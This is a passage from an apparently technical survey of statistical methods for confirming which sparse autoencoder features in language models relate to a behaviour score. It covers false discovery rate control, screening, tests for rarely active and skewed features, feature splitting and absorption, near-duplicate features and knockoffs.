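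A simulation by Deng and Zhang is better evidence of what happens when a test and a definition of error don't match than of how badly correlation can affect Benjamini-Hochberg. It had 1,024 observations of 5,000 variables, of which the first 20 were relevant, and the correlation between variables halved with each step along the sequence. At a target of 0.1, the average share of false positives was 0.41 for Benjamini-Hochberg and 0.13 for Benjamini-Yekutieli. Deng and Zhang attribute this to the complex dependence among the test statistics. However, they count a discovery as false if the variable adds nothing to the 20 relevant ones, which is the conditional null, while their statistic tests the marginal null. Every variable in this design has some correlation with the outcome through its neighbours, so none of the discoveries is false under the marginal null.

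Even when the FDR guarantee holds, correlation can make the result of a single study unpredictable. Suppose 10 of 50 survivors are relevant and have tiny p-values, and the other 40 are irrelevant and form four groups of ten near-identical features. At $q = 0.1$, Benjamini-Hochberg selects a whole group if its shared p-value is below 0.04. In about 85% of studies it selects no group, and the list has no errors. In the other 15% it selects at least one, and half or more of the list is false. The share of false positives averages 0.08, which is below $q$, but no single study has a share near that average. If the 40 irrelevant features were independent, the list would usually contain zero to two errors and would very rarely be half false.

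Some methods instead limit the probability that the proportion of false discoveries exceeds a chosen value, which Hemerik calls false discovery exceedance control. Carlson would like this guarantee for autoencoder features, but it requires $k$ to grow with the number of features, which current bootstrap theory does not allow.

### Setting the shortlist by error rate

In the screening stage, the same ideas can replace the shortlist's fixed length, which takes no account of how many features are relevant.

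In 2012, Zhao and Li proposed a simple alternative for survival data that keeps every feature whose standardised statistic exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1-q/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function and $q$ is the acceptable false positive rate per feature. Dedecker, Guedj and Taupin (2024), in *Asymptotic confidence interval for R² in multiple linear regression*, adapted this rule to work without a regression model. They simulated a yes/no outcome with 1,000 variables, 14 of which correlated with it. At $q = 0.15$ the rule kept 86% of the 14 with 500 observations and 99% with 2,000, while the false positive rate stayed at about 0.15. They left to future work the proof that the rule keeps the relevant variables and controls the false positive rate. With a dictionary of 24,576 features, $q = 0.15$ would keep about 3,700 irrelevant ones, and setting $q$ near 0.002 would reduce this to about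 50.

Deng and Zhang choose the threshold to control the false discovery rate (FDR). For each variable, they sort the observations by its value, cut them into slices and measure how similar the outcomes within each slice are, which also detects non-linear relationships. They then apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. On gene activity in 120 rats, with a target FDR of 0.1, the procedure kept 39 of 1,000 genes, compared with 25 under the $n/\log n$ rule. When they replaced the other 961 genes with noise, it selected the same 39 genes and one noise variable.

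Their theorem establishes both sure screening and FDR control, but the FDR part requires $p\log p/s$ to be small compared with the cube root of the number of slices, where $s$ is the number of relevant variables. In their own simulation, $p\log p/s$ is about 2,100 and the cube root is about 3. The condition is realistic only if a substantial share of all variables are relevant, which researchers seldom expect of a dictionary.

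Liu, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Feature Screening and FDR Control with Knockoff Features*, first keep a generous shortlist, ranked by a measure of dependence that needs no regression model and tolerates heavy tails, and then select from it with knockoffs at a chosen FDR. Their theorem guarantees both sure screening and FDR control if the target FDR is at least $1/s$, where $s$ is the number of relevant features, so with five relevant features the target can't be below 0.2. The theorem does not limit the correlations among features, but it assumes that every relevant feature has a clear marginal association with the outcome, which rules out cancellation.

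If the shortlisted features will be tested again on a fresh sample, the screening threshold does not have to control errors, and an error rate is just one way to choose the length of the shortlist.

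## Rarely active, skewed features and the accuracy of p-values

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods guarantee familywise error control only when the p-values are valid. Most researchers compute them with a t-test, which assumes that averages over many prompts are roughly Gaussian. For a feature that is zero on most prompts, this approximation is poor, and it is worst in the far tail, where a threshold of 0.000002 lies.

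### How often features activate

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured activity over 128,000 tokens in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The median feature with a close counterpart in a conventional dictionary was active on at least 2.5% of tokens, and the median feature without one on 0.8% to 1.0%. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), the autoencoder activates 32 of its 4,096 features at a time, so the average feature is active on 0.78% of tokens. Individual features vary widely around such averages. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that a very small number of features were active almost everywhere, while one of the most interpretable was active at 159 token positions, or 0.03%. Larger dictionaries have rarer features. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet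 dictionary, fewer than 300 of 34 million features are active per token, so the average feature is active on fewer than one token in 100,000.

Pooling over tokens raises these rates. If a feature is active on each token with probability 0.8%, independently of the others, its average over the last three tokens is above zero for 2.4% of prompts, or about seven in 300. Its maximum over 100 tokens is above zero for 55%. Real activations cluster in particular texts, so the true shares are lower. In the published Pythia-70M dictionary that Enkhbayar used, the ten top-ranked features were active on between 5% and 74% of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. But those ten came from a shortlist of the most active features, so a typical feature is active much less often.

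The "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small was active on 45 of 300 prompts. The group averages that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi report imply that its mean value when active was about 15, both where the model failed and where it succeeded. Almost all of its information about failure therefore came from whether it activated rather than how strongly.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is: $\gamma = E[(X-\mu)^3]/\sigma^3$, which is zero for a symmetric one. For a feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength, active on a share $q$ of prompts,

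$$\gamma = \frac{1-2q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

The skewness is about 2 at $q = 15\%$ and about 10 at $q = 1\%$. A long right tail makes it larger. For example, if the non-zero values follow an exponential distribution, the skewness at $q = 1\%$ is about 21.

### What skewness does to a t-test

A t-statistic divides a mean by its estimated standard error. With right-skewed data the two move together, because a sample that happens to miss the rare large values has both a low mean and a small standard error. Low means therefore look more significant than they are, and high means look less significant. Delaigle, Hall and Jin (2010), in *Robustness and accuracy of methods for high dimensional data analysis*, give the size of the error for a single sample of $n$ observations:

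$$P(T > z) \approx \{1-\Phi(z)\}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma z^3}{3\sqrt n}\right).$$

The error grows with the cube of $z$. With 300 observations and a skewness of only 1, the lower tail at $z = -1.96$ is about 16% larger than the Gaussian tail. At $z = -4.75$, the cut-off for 24,576 tests, it is nearly eight times as large as the Gaussian tail.

To compare failures with successes we need the two-sample version, which Chang, Shao and Zhou (2016) prove in *Cramér-type moderate deviations for Studentized two-sample U-statistics with applications*. It covers Welch's t-test, which estimates a separate variance for each group. If a feature has the same distribution in groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts, the exponent becomes

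$$-\frac{\gamma z^3\,(n_1^{-2}-n_2^{-2})}{3\,(n_1^{-1}+n_2^{-1})^{3/2}}.$$

With equal groups this is zero, which is a good reason to aim for as many failures as successes in a confirmation sample. With 61 failures and 239 successes, an unrelated feature with a skewness of 1 is about 21 times as likely to appear more active on successes at the 24,576-test cut-off as the Gaussian tail implies. At the cut-off for 50 tests, the factor is about 2.7.

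Most features are far more skewed than that, and the formula no longer applies to them. It is valid only up to some constant times $\sqrt{qn}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller group, so accuracy depends more on the number of active prompts than on the total number of prompts. A feature active on 1% of prompts would, on average, be active on fewer than one of 61 failures.

Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap*, show that for skewed data the error rate over $N$ tests stays accurate only if $\log N$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Liu and Shao (2013), in *Phase Transition and Regularized Bootstrap in Large Scale t-tests*, prove that well beyond this limit the false discovery rate of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tends to one. For 300 prompts, $n^{1/3}$ is 6.7, while $\log N$ is 10.1 for the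 whole dictionary and 3.9 for a shortlist of 50. The limit describes a rate of growth, not a cut-off, but the comparison favours the shortlist.

Bootstrap p-values, which come from resampling the data, remove the main error caused by skewness. In theory they allow $\log N$ to grow almost as fast as $n^{1/2}$. Fan, Hall and Yao found them more accurate than t-test p-values in simulations with 20 and 50 observations, but the simulated data had a skewness below 0.07, so this is weak evidence about features. The theory also requires bounded or very light-tailed data, and Liu and Shao found the bootstrap very conservative otherwise. Their remedy is to set extreme values to zero before resampling. This could erase an on/off feature that is active on 1% of prompts, because every activation is about ten standard deviations from the mean. A more basic problem is that some resamples contain no activations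 of a rare feature, about 5% of them if the feature is active on three of 300 prompts.

### Counting activations exactly

Fisher's exact test needs no approximation. It reduces each feature to active or inactive, takes as given how many prompts are active and how many are failures, and calculates how often chance alone would produce an overlap at least as extreme. For a feature that is active on $k$ of 300 prompts, all of them among the 61 failures, the p-value is

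$$p = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{61-i}{300-i}.$$

A feature that is active only on failures has a p-value of $1.08\times10^{-5}$ with seven activations and $1.99\times10^{-6}$ with eight. The Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 features is $2.03\times10^{-6}$, so such a feature needs at least eight activations to pass. If we test only 50 features, the threshold is 0.001 and five activations are enough, with a p-value of 0.0003.

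Splitting the prompts removes this advantage. If half of the 300 prompts are used to select the 50 features, the other half has only about 30 failures. A feature still needs five activations, so it has to be active on about 17% of failures, compared with 13% in a single test of the whole dictionary.

The exact test also shows how inaccurate the t-tests are. For on/off features, the table compares it with the t-test for a correlation, which pools the variance of the two groups, and with Welch's test on 60 degrees of freedom, which Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose.

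| Prompts on which the feature is active | Fisher's exact test | Correlation t-test | Welch's t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 failures, no successes | $5.8\times10^{-5}$ | $6\times10^{-7}$ | 0.013 |
| 8 failures, no successes | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ | $6\times10^{-9}$ | 0.004 |
| 25 successes, no failures | 0.004 | 0.008 | $1.9\times10^{-6}$ |

The correlation test is too lenient on features that are active only on failures. An unrelated feature active on six random prompts passes the 24,576-test threshold about 28 times as often as it should. Welch's test is much too strict on the same features, which would need 20 activations, all on failures, to pass. But it is far too lenient on features that are inactive on every failure, because their variance among failures is zero and the test treats their failure average as known exactly. A feature that activates on 25 random prompts is inactive on all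 61 failures 0.26% of the time, nearly 1,300 times the threshold. Twenty independent features of this kind would use up the whole 5% familywise error rate.

Geneticists have the same difficulty with rare variants, which few people in a study carry. *The effect of rare variants on inflation of the test statistics* simulated 1,000 data sets of 100,000 variants each. For variants with fewer than 20 carriers, the score test and the likelihood ratio test produced statistics that were too large, and the Wald test, which divides a coefficient by its standard error, produced statistics that were too small. For a yes/no outcome and one variable, the score statistic is the squared correlation multiplied by the sample size. Above 20 carriers, all three tests were about right on average, but accurate p-values in the far tail require more carriers. *Identification of low frequency and rare variants for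 hypertension using sparse-data methods* examined a variant with 87 carriers and found that p-values were close to their expected distribution except at the extreme end, where every test appeared too lenient.

A researcher can recover some power by counting activations before looking at outcomes. A feature with too few activations to pass the threshold cannot become a false positive, so the researcher can leave it out of the Bonferroni correction. If only 4,000 of the 24,576 features are active on seven or more prompts, the threshold rises to $1.25\times10^{-5}$, and a feature needs only seven activations on failures to pass, instead of eight. The gain is small because each further activation on a failure divides the p-value by about five.

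### Rare features need prompts that elicit them

Suppose a feature is active on 1% of prompts, and the model fails on all of those prompts, compared with about 20% of prompts overall. No feature that rare could predict failure better, but we would still need about 1,140 random prompts for an 80% chance of confirming it in a test of the whole dictionary. With that many prompts, the feature must be active on at least nine to pass the test. If it were active on only 0.1% of prompts, we would need about 11,400.

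Writing prompts that activate a rare feature is more efficient than random sampling, which would take about 4,000 prompts to collect 40 activations of a feature active on 1% of them. With 40 prompts that activate the feature and 40 similar ones that don't, if the model fails on 24 of the first group and 8 of the second, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.0006, which passes the threshold for 50 features. Because each rare feature needs its own prompts, this method is practical for a shortlist but not for a dictionary, so it is another good use of a second stage.

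The test is still valid as long as the researcher chooses the prompts by the feature's activity rather than by the model's answers. The result then describes the chosen mix of prompts, not ordinary use. The two groups should also match in topic, length and format, because the test may otherwise detect a difference in one of these instead.

A continuous behaviour score helps as well. With 300 distinct scores, a rank test can compare the prompts on which a feature is active with the rest. If a feature is active on three prompts and these have the three lowest scores, the two-sided p-value is

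$$2\Big/\binom{300}{3} \approx 4.5\times10^{-7}.$$

So in the best case, three activations can be enough for the whole dictionary and two for a shortlist of 50, while a yes/no score needs at least eight and five. Using ranks matters here because an ordinary regression of a skewed score on a rare feature has the same problem as the t-test. *Type I error rates of rare single nucleotide variants are inflated* reports too many false positives when simple linear regression is used to test rare genetic variants, which is the equivalent problem in genetics.

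### Screening when a few activations dominate

Large activations also distort the ranking. Suppose a feature is active on 40 of the 300 prompts, and the model fails on 24 of those 40 but on only 37 of the other 260. If all the feature's activations have the same strength, its correlation with failure is 0.39. If one activation, on a prompt where the model succeeds, is instead 15 times as strong as the rest, the correlation falls to 0.12, even though the feature is active on the same prompts. That is below the cut-off of about 0.18 for a shortlist of 50.

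Rare features can also add false positives to a shortlist. An unrelated feature active on only three prompts has a 0.8% chance that all three are failures, which would give it a correlation of 0.20, above the cut-off. An unrelated feature with roughly bell-shaped activations exceeds the cut-off only 0.2% of the time. Requiring a minimum number of active prompts before screening removes the rarest features without using the outcome.

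Statisticians have developed several replacements for the Pearson correlation. All of them drop the linear model, Gaussian noise and the spherical symmetry condition.

**Generalised linear models.** Fan and Song (2010) fit a separate model for each feature, such as a logistic regression for a yes/no outcome, and rank the features by the size of the fitted slope:

$$(\hat\beta_{j0},\hat\beta_j) = \arg\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\,b(\beta_0+\beta X_{ij}) - Y_i(\beta_0+\beta X_{ij})\right],$$

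with $b(\theta) = \log(1+e^\theta)$ for logistic regression. This suits the outcome better but not the features. If a feature is active on a single prompt and the model fails there, the best-fitting slope is infinite, so the feature goes to the top of the ranking. Ranking by improvement in likelihood avoids this. Large activations keep much of their influence, because the model still uses their size.

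**Rank correlation.** Li, Peng, Zhang and Zhu (2012) use a form of Kendall's $\tau$, which depends only on the order of the values:

$$\omega_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq l}I(X_{ij}<X_{lj})\,I(Y_i<Y_l)-\frac14.$$

Because $\omega_j$ uses only ranks, one enormous activation counts no more than any other top value. However, subtracting $\tfrac14$ in its formula is correct only when there are no ties. A feature that never activates has $\omega_j = -\tfrac14$, the largest absolute value possible, so the formula would rank dead features first. Correcting for ties and dividing by the standard error solves this. For an on/off feature and a yes/no score, the corrected statistic reduces to the ordinary correlation, so using ranks protects against large activations but not against rarity.

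**Distance correlation.** Li, Zhong and Zhu (2012) compare the distances between pairs of prompts. With $(X',Y')$ and $(X'',Y'')$ as independent copies of $(X,Y)$,

$$\mathrm{dcov}^2(X,Y) = E|X-X'||Y-Y'| + E|X-X'|\,E|Y-Y'| - 2E|X-X'||Y-Y''|,$$

and dividing by $\sqrt{\mathrm{dcov}^2(X,X)\,\mathrm{dcov}^2(Y,Y)}$ gives the squared distance correlation. It is zero only if the two variables are independent, so it also finds a feature that is linked to failure at medium strength but not at low or high strength. Because it uses distances, large activations still have extra weight. The projection correlation of Liu and colleagues avoids this. For a single feature, it uses only whether two prompts lie on the same side of a third. Its formula divides zero by zero when values tie, however, which happens constantly with a feature that is mostly zero.

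**Sliced independence tests.** For $n$ prompts sorted by the feature's value into $H$ slices of $c$, the statistic of Deng and Zhang is

$$\hat S = 1-\frac{n-1}{c-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i<l}|r_{(h,i)}-r_{(h,l)}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i(n-R_i)},$$

where $r_{(h,i)}$ is the rank of the outcome for prompt $i$ in slice $h$, and $R_i$ is the corresponding rank in the whole sample. If outcomes within a slice resemble each other more than outcomes in general, $\hat S$ is positive. With a rare feature, nearly every slice consists of zeros in arbitrary order. If the software keeps the order of the data file, and the file groups similar prompts together, those slices will show a dependence that has nothing to do with the feature. Random tie-breaking prevents this but leaves little power. A feature active on eight failures and no successes, which just passes Fisher's test for the whole dictionary,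 would reach only about three standard deviations with slices of ten prompts.

| Statistic | What its sure screening guarantee assumes about the features | Association each relevant feature must have alone |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | Exponentially light tails | A minimum covariance with the outcome |
| Rank correlation | A finite variance | A minimum monotone association |
| Distance correlation | Exponentially light tails, for the outcome as well | A minimum dependence of any form |
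| Projection correlation | No condition on tails, but enough variation in every feature | A minimum projection correlation |
| Sliced independence | Outcome probabilities that vary smoothly with the feature, and a limit on its tails | A minimum dependence of any form |

As the last column shows, all of these methods still require each relevant feature to be detectable on its own, so they can all miss a feature when other features cancel its effect.

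### Matching the test to the feature and the outcome

For the marginal null, these choices avoid most of the problems above.

| Feature | Behaviour score | Screen by | Confirm with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely active | Yes/no | Correlation after recoding the feature as on/off | Fisher's exact test |
| Rarely active | Continuous | Difference in average rank between active and inactive prompts, in standard errors | Exact or permutation rank test |
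| Often active, strength matters | Yes/no | Tie-corrected rank correlation | Mann–Whitney statistic with permutation p-values |
| Often active, strength matters | Continuous | Tie-corrected rank correlation | The same statistic with permutation p-values |
| Linked to the behaviour only at some strengths | Either | Distance correlation | The same statistic with permutation p-values |

Chang and colleagues repeat a warning that researchers often misuse the Mann–Whitney test to compare means or medians, because the test is valid only if the two distributions are identical under the null hypothesis. The marginal null hypothesis here is that they are identical, so the warning does not apply. The permutation maximum is also valid whatever the shape of a feature's distribution, although rarely active features can raise its threshold for all the others.

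Testing the conditional null for rare features is harder, because the test has to hold the other survivors fixed. With a yes/no score, an ordinary logistic regression gives infinite coefficients when a feature is active only on failures. Wang (2014), in *Firth logistic regression for rare variant association tests*, recommends Firth's method, which maximises

$$\ell(\beta)+\tfrac12\log\det I(\beta)$$

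instead of the log-likelihood $\ell(\beta)$ alone, where $I(\beta)$ is the Fisher information matrix. The added term keeps the coefficients finite. The p-values are still approximate, so it is worth checking them by simulation: fit the model without the feature, generate new outcomes from it many times, and count how often the test declares the feature positive.

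## What a confirmed feature tracks when features overlap

Barring a false positive, a feature confirmed under the marginal null correlates with the behaviour score. The researcher still has to work out what the feature tracks, which is hard when other features in the dictionary carry part of the same information.

### How features come to overlap

A large dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which is called splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase l and another for those that start with an uppercase L in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. They count splits with a probe that predicts a token's first letter from $k$ features, adding one to the count for each further feature that raises the probe's F1 score, which combines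 precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Using this kind of count, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *C²R* averages between 1.1 and 1.6 features per letter for standard dictionaries.

These low averages leave out features that each add only a little. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues found a yes/no property of word position split across at least ten features in GPT-2 small, on the same kind of name-prediction task that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied. Each of the ten activates on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets barely overlap. The training objective alone can produce such splits. In a simulation with two true features, Makelov and colleagues built a random dictionary of 1,000 features that had a lower training loss than the best two-feature dictionary over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

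Splitting makes a concept much harder to confirm. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, model a feature that splits into pieces that are never active together. The similarity of each piece to the whole, measured without subtracting means, is the square root of its share of the squared activation. For ten equal pieces, that is about 0.32. Ordinary correlations are lower still. If a concept is present in a share $c$ of prompts, a piece is active on a share $a$ of prompts, all of them containing the concept, and the behaviour depends only on the concept, then

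$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{piece}, Y) = \mathrm{corr}(\text{concept}, Y)\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-c)}{c(1-a)}}.$$

If a concept is present in half of all prompts and correlates with the score at 0.5, a single feature for it needs about 60 fresh prompts for 80% power at the threshold for 50 tests. If ten features each cover a tenth of the concept, each correlates with the score at only 0.11 and needs about 1,290 prompts.

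Absorption occurs when a specific feature replaces a general feature on some of the inputs the general feature would otherwise cover. Chanin and colleagues describe a feature that activates on most words starting with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" activates there instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. When they set the "short" feature to zero on that word, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 units relative to the other letters. Setting any other feature to zero changed this relative score by less than 0.5.

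The sparsity penalty causes absorption. If two perpendicular directions are both present at strength 1, representing them with two features gives a total penalty of 2, while using one feature along their sum gives $\sqrt2$. Since "short" always starts with S, training can reduce the penalty this way every time the word occurs, without making the reconstruction less accurate.

Published absorption rates vary widely. The rate is the share of tokens on which a probe detects the first letter but the letter's own features do not activate and a more specific feature represents the letter instead. For dictionaries of 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, Jin and colleagues measured a rate of 19% with a standard design and 3.6% with a Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Their method, which penalises features that point in similar directions, reduced the rate on Gemma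 2 2B to 6.6% without the slight loss of reconstruction accuracy that the Matryoshka design caused. Standard dictionaries had a rate of 15% on Llama-3-8B and 0.7% on Qwen3-8B. Average rates reached about 35% in the dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested.

Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption, because it requires the general feature to be completely inactive and a single specific feature to dominate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that they chose the measure's thresholds by hand and did not estimate its false positives. All these rates come from first-letter spelling, so they are weak evidence of how often absorption affects other features, such as one for dangerous requests.

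Both the general and the specific feature can be confirmed. In a toy example by Chanin and colleagues, a general concept is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. After absorption, the general feature is active only on the 20% of inputs that contain the general concept without the specific one. If a behaviour depends only on the general concept, the formula above gives the general feature 87% of the concept's correlation with the score and the specific feature 40%. A researcher might conclude that the specific concept matters in its own right. The two features have a correlation of $-0.11$, so a search for positively correlated features would not reveal that they share a concept.

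Features also overlap because their concepts occur in the same texts. *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* reports clusters of features in GPT-2 small that activate together, especially in small dictionaries. The features in one cluster jointly describe position within a URL. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) measured co-occurrence as the correlation between two features' on/off values across tokens. Over all 209 million pairs of features in a dictionary for GPT-2 large, the average absolute correlation was only 0.0023.

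Even with that average, every feature could have a correlation above 0.5 with as many as 93 others. Two features that are each active on 0.3% of tokens, the average rate in this dictionary, have a correlation of $-0.003$ if they never activate on the same token, so the average mostly reflects pairs with no tokens in common. Two features can also overlap more across prompts than across tokens, because they can activate on different words of the same prompt.

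A single feature can also cover several concepts. Levinson found one that responded to the word "too" whether it meant "excessively" or "also". Confirming such a feature does not show which sense is related to the behaviour. In the experiments in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), however, concepts were each spread over many features, but no feature corresponded to more than one concept. How a dictionary divides concepts among its features probably depends on its size, its training and which concepts researchers look for.

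### Why more data makes the list longer

Under the marginal null, a feature that correlates with the score only because it correlates with a relevant feature still counts as a true positive. Error control therefore holds, but the list of confirmed features may be too long to be useful. Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, and others correlate with the score only through it. With 1,000 prompts, a single round of tests on 24,576 features has at least 80% power to detect each feature whose correlation with the first is 0.35 or more. With 10,000 prompts, a correlation of 0.11 is enough.

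With 10,000 prompts, any sample correlation above $4.75/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or about 0.048, is significant after a Bonferroni correction for the whole dictionary. If the model fails on 20% of prompts and a feature is active on half of all prompts, a correlation of 0.048 means that the model fails 21.9% of the time when the feature is active and 18.1% when it is not. Slight differences in topic, length or style could easily produce a gap of that size, and few features in ordinary text are likely to have exactly zero correlation with a behaviour.

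Instead of testing whether a correlation is zero, the researcher can test whether it exceeds a minimum worth reporting. The null hypothesis becomes $|\rho_j| \leq \rho_0$, and the test statistic is

$$Z_j = \left(\operatorname{artanh}|r_j| - \operatorname{artanh}\rho_0\right)\sqrt{n-3}.$$

With Bonferroni's correction for $m$ features, feature $j$ passes if $Z_j > z_{\alpha/m}$. The cut-off is one-sided because only correlations above the minimum, $\rho_0$, qualify. If $\rho_0\sqrt n$ is below about 2, $z_{\alpha/2m}$ is safer, because chance can then push a correlation past the cut-off in either direction. The corresponding p-values, $1-\Phi(Z_j)$, also work with Holm's method. With 10,000 prompts and $\rho_0 = 0.1$, the sample correlation must exceed 0.145 when testing the whole dictionary and 0.130 when testing 50 survivors.

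The researcher has to choose $\rho_0$ before seeing the results, ideally based on how the features will be used. A higher $\rho_0$ requires more data. If 50 features survive screening, detecting one with a true correlation of 0.2 at 80% power takes about 1,480 fresh prompts when $\rho_0$ is 0.1, compared with about 420 for a test against zero.

The formula treats features as roughly bell-shaped, which is wrong for rare ones. For a rarely active feature and a yes/no score, Fisher's exact test has a version with a minimum odds ratio $\theta_0$. If $F$ of $n$ prompts are failures and the feature is active on $a$ prompts, $k$ of them failures, the p-value is

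$$p = \frac{\sum_{x\geq k}\binom{F}{x}\binom{n-F}{a-x}\theta_0^{\,x}}{\sum_{x}\binom{F}{x}\binom{n-F}{a-x}\theta_0^{\,x}}.$$

With $\theta_0 = 1$ this is the ordinary one-sided test. The earlier feature, active on eight of 300 prompts, all among the 61 failures, just passed the ordinary test for the whole dictionary. Against a minimum odds ratio of 3, its p-value is 0.0009, which is low enough to pass with a shortlist of 50 features but not with the whole dictionary. Shuffling the scores can't replace either test, because it removes any association with the features and so simulates only the null hypothesis of zero association.

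Requiring a minimum effect size removes distant correlates from the list but not near-copies. The researcher has to test the conditional null to separate a relevant feature from its near-copies.

### When screening misses a relevant feature

A regression on the survivors, as in screen and clean, can go wrong when screening misses a relevant feature. Take the two features from the earlier refusal example, A for dangerous subjects and C for fictional framing, and suppose that the refusal score is

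$$Y = A - 2C + \varepsilon,$$

where the features have variance 1 and the noise has variance 6. A and C correlate at 0.5. A third feature, B, responds to chemistry vocabulary. It correlates with A at 0.6 and not at all with C, and it has no effect of its own.

| Feature | Coefficient | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| A, dangerous subjects | 1 | 0 |
| B, chemistry vocabulary | 0 | 0.2 |
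| C, fictional framing | $-2$ | $-0.5$ |

A's correlation with the score is zero because its link to C cancels its own effect. With 24,576 features and 500 screening prompts, the correlation cut-off for a shortlist of 50 is about 0.14. C always passes, B passes just over 90% of the time, and A passes only by chance, in about one in 500 studies.

The researcher now regresses the score on the 50 survivors, using 500 fresh prompts. If A were among the survivors, B's true coefficient would be zero. Without A, it is 0.6, because B is the best available substitute. The expected t-statistic is about 5 and the threshold is 3.29, so B passes about 95% of the time if it is on the shortlist. Nearly nine in ten studies would therefore report B, although the conditional null is true for it and the intended error rate is 5%. Using more prompts would make this error more likely.

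A dictionary can lack the relevant feature, in which case even perfect screening cannot find it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Leask and colleagues copied features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one for the same activations. Adding all the features that had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

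*Principled Inference in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models via Local Conditional Sparsity* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to avoid the screening error. To test feature $j$, the method first predicts it from all the other features using a lasso regression and keeps those with non-zero coefficients, its neighbours. It then regresses the outcome on feature $j$ and its neighbours alone. Once the regression accounts for the neighbours, feature $j$ has no remaining linear relationship with any other feature, so leaving out other relevant features does not bias its coefficient. In the example, B's neighbours are A and C. The lasso would find A because A predicts B, whether or not A correlates with the score.

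This suits language models because the search for neighbours needs no behaviour scores and can use any number of unlabelled prompts. A researcher could also apply it to only the 50 survivors and correct for 50 tests. But the theory requires the number of neighbours to be small compared with the square root of the number of scored prompts, which is about 32 for 1,000 prompts. It also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix to stay above a positive constant. As with iterative screening, near-duplicate features come close to violating that condition.

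### The limit for near-duplicates

No better test can fully solve the problem of near-duplicates. Wasserman and Roeder prove this with two models of the same three variables. In model 1 the outcome depends on $X_1$, and $X_2$ is an irrelevant near-copy of $X_1$. In model 2 the roles are reversed. If the copies are close enough, the two models produce almost the same data: the probability of any event in a sample of $n$ observations differs between them by at most some small $\varepsilon$. A procedure with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ reports $X_2$ with probability at most $\alpha$ under model 1, so under model 2

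$$P_2(\text{report } X_2) \;\leq\; P_1(\text{report } X_2) + \varepsilon \;\leq\; \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

Under model 2, however, $X_2$ is the relevant variable, so its chance of discovery is barely higher than the error rate.

How close is close enough depends on the sample size. Suppose the relevant feature correlates with the score at 0.3, the copy correlates with the feature at $r$, and there are 500 fresh prompts. Even a researcher who knows everything except which of the two is relevant cannot exceed a power of about

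$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2n\psi^2(1-r)} - 1.645\right)$$

with a 5% error rate, where $\psi^2 = 0.099$ is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. The table compares this limit with an ordinary regression on 50 survivors with Bonferroni's correction.

| Correlation between the copies | Highest possible power | Power of the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 72% | 11% |
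| 0.99 | 26% | 0.9% |
| 0.999 | 9% | 0.1% |

Under the marginal null, both features would pass almost every time. Under the conditional null, the chance of passing depends on $n(1-r)$, so copies with a correlation of 0.99 need ten times as many prompts as copies with a correlation of 0.9, and no number of prompts is enough for exact copies.

If a regression on the features that survived screening confirms none of them, they may include no relevant feature, or they may include several copies of one.

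### Knockoffs

Knockoffs test the conditional null differently, by comparing every feature with an artificial counterpart. Candès and colleagues introduced the Model-X version in 2018. It requires the researcher to know the joint distribution of the features, but it needs no model of how the outcome depends on them. The procedure has five steps.

1. Generate a knockoff $\tilde X_j$ for every feature without looking at the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
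2. Fit one model, such as a lasso regression, to the real features and the knockoffs together.
3. Compute $W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, the absolute coefficient of each feature minus that of its knockoff.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ among the absolute values of the $W_j$ for which
$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\max(1, \#\{j : W_j \geq t\})} \leq q.$$
5. Select every feature with $W_j \geq t$.

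If the conditional null is true for a feature, the feature and its knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of values below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant features lie above $t$. Adding 1 to that number makes the false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee exact at any sample size. It also means that the procedure selects either no features or at least $1/q$ of them, which is ten at $q = 0.1$.

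Knockoffs are less suited to controlling the familywise error rate. If a researcher goes through the features in order of $|W_j|$ and stops at the first negative $W_j$, each irrelevant feature has an even chance of having a positive $W_j$. The probability of $k$ or more false positives is then at most $2^{-k}$, which is about 3% for $k = 5$ but 50% for $k = 1$.

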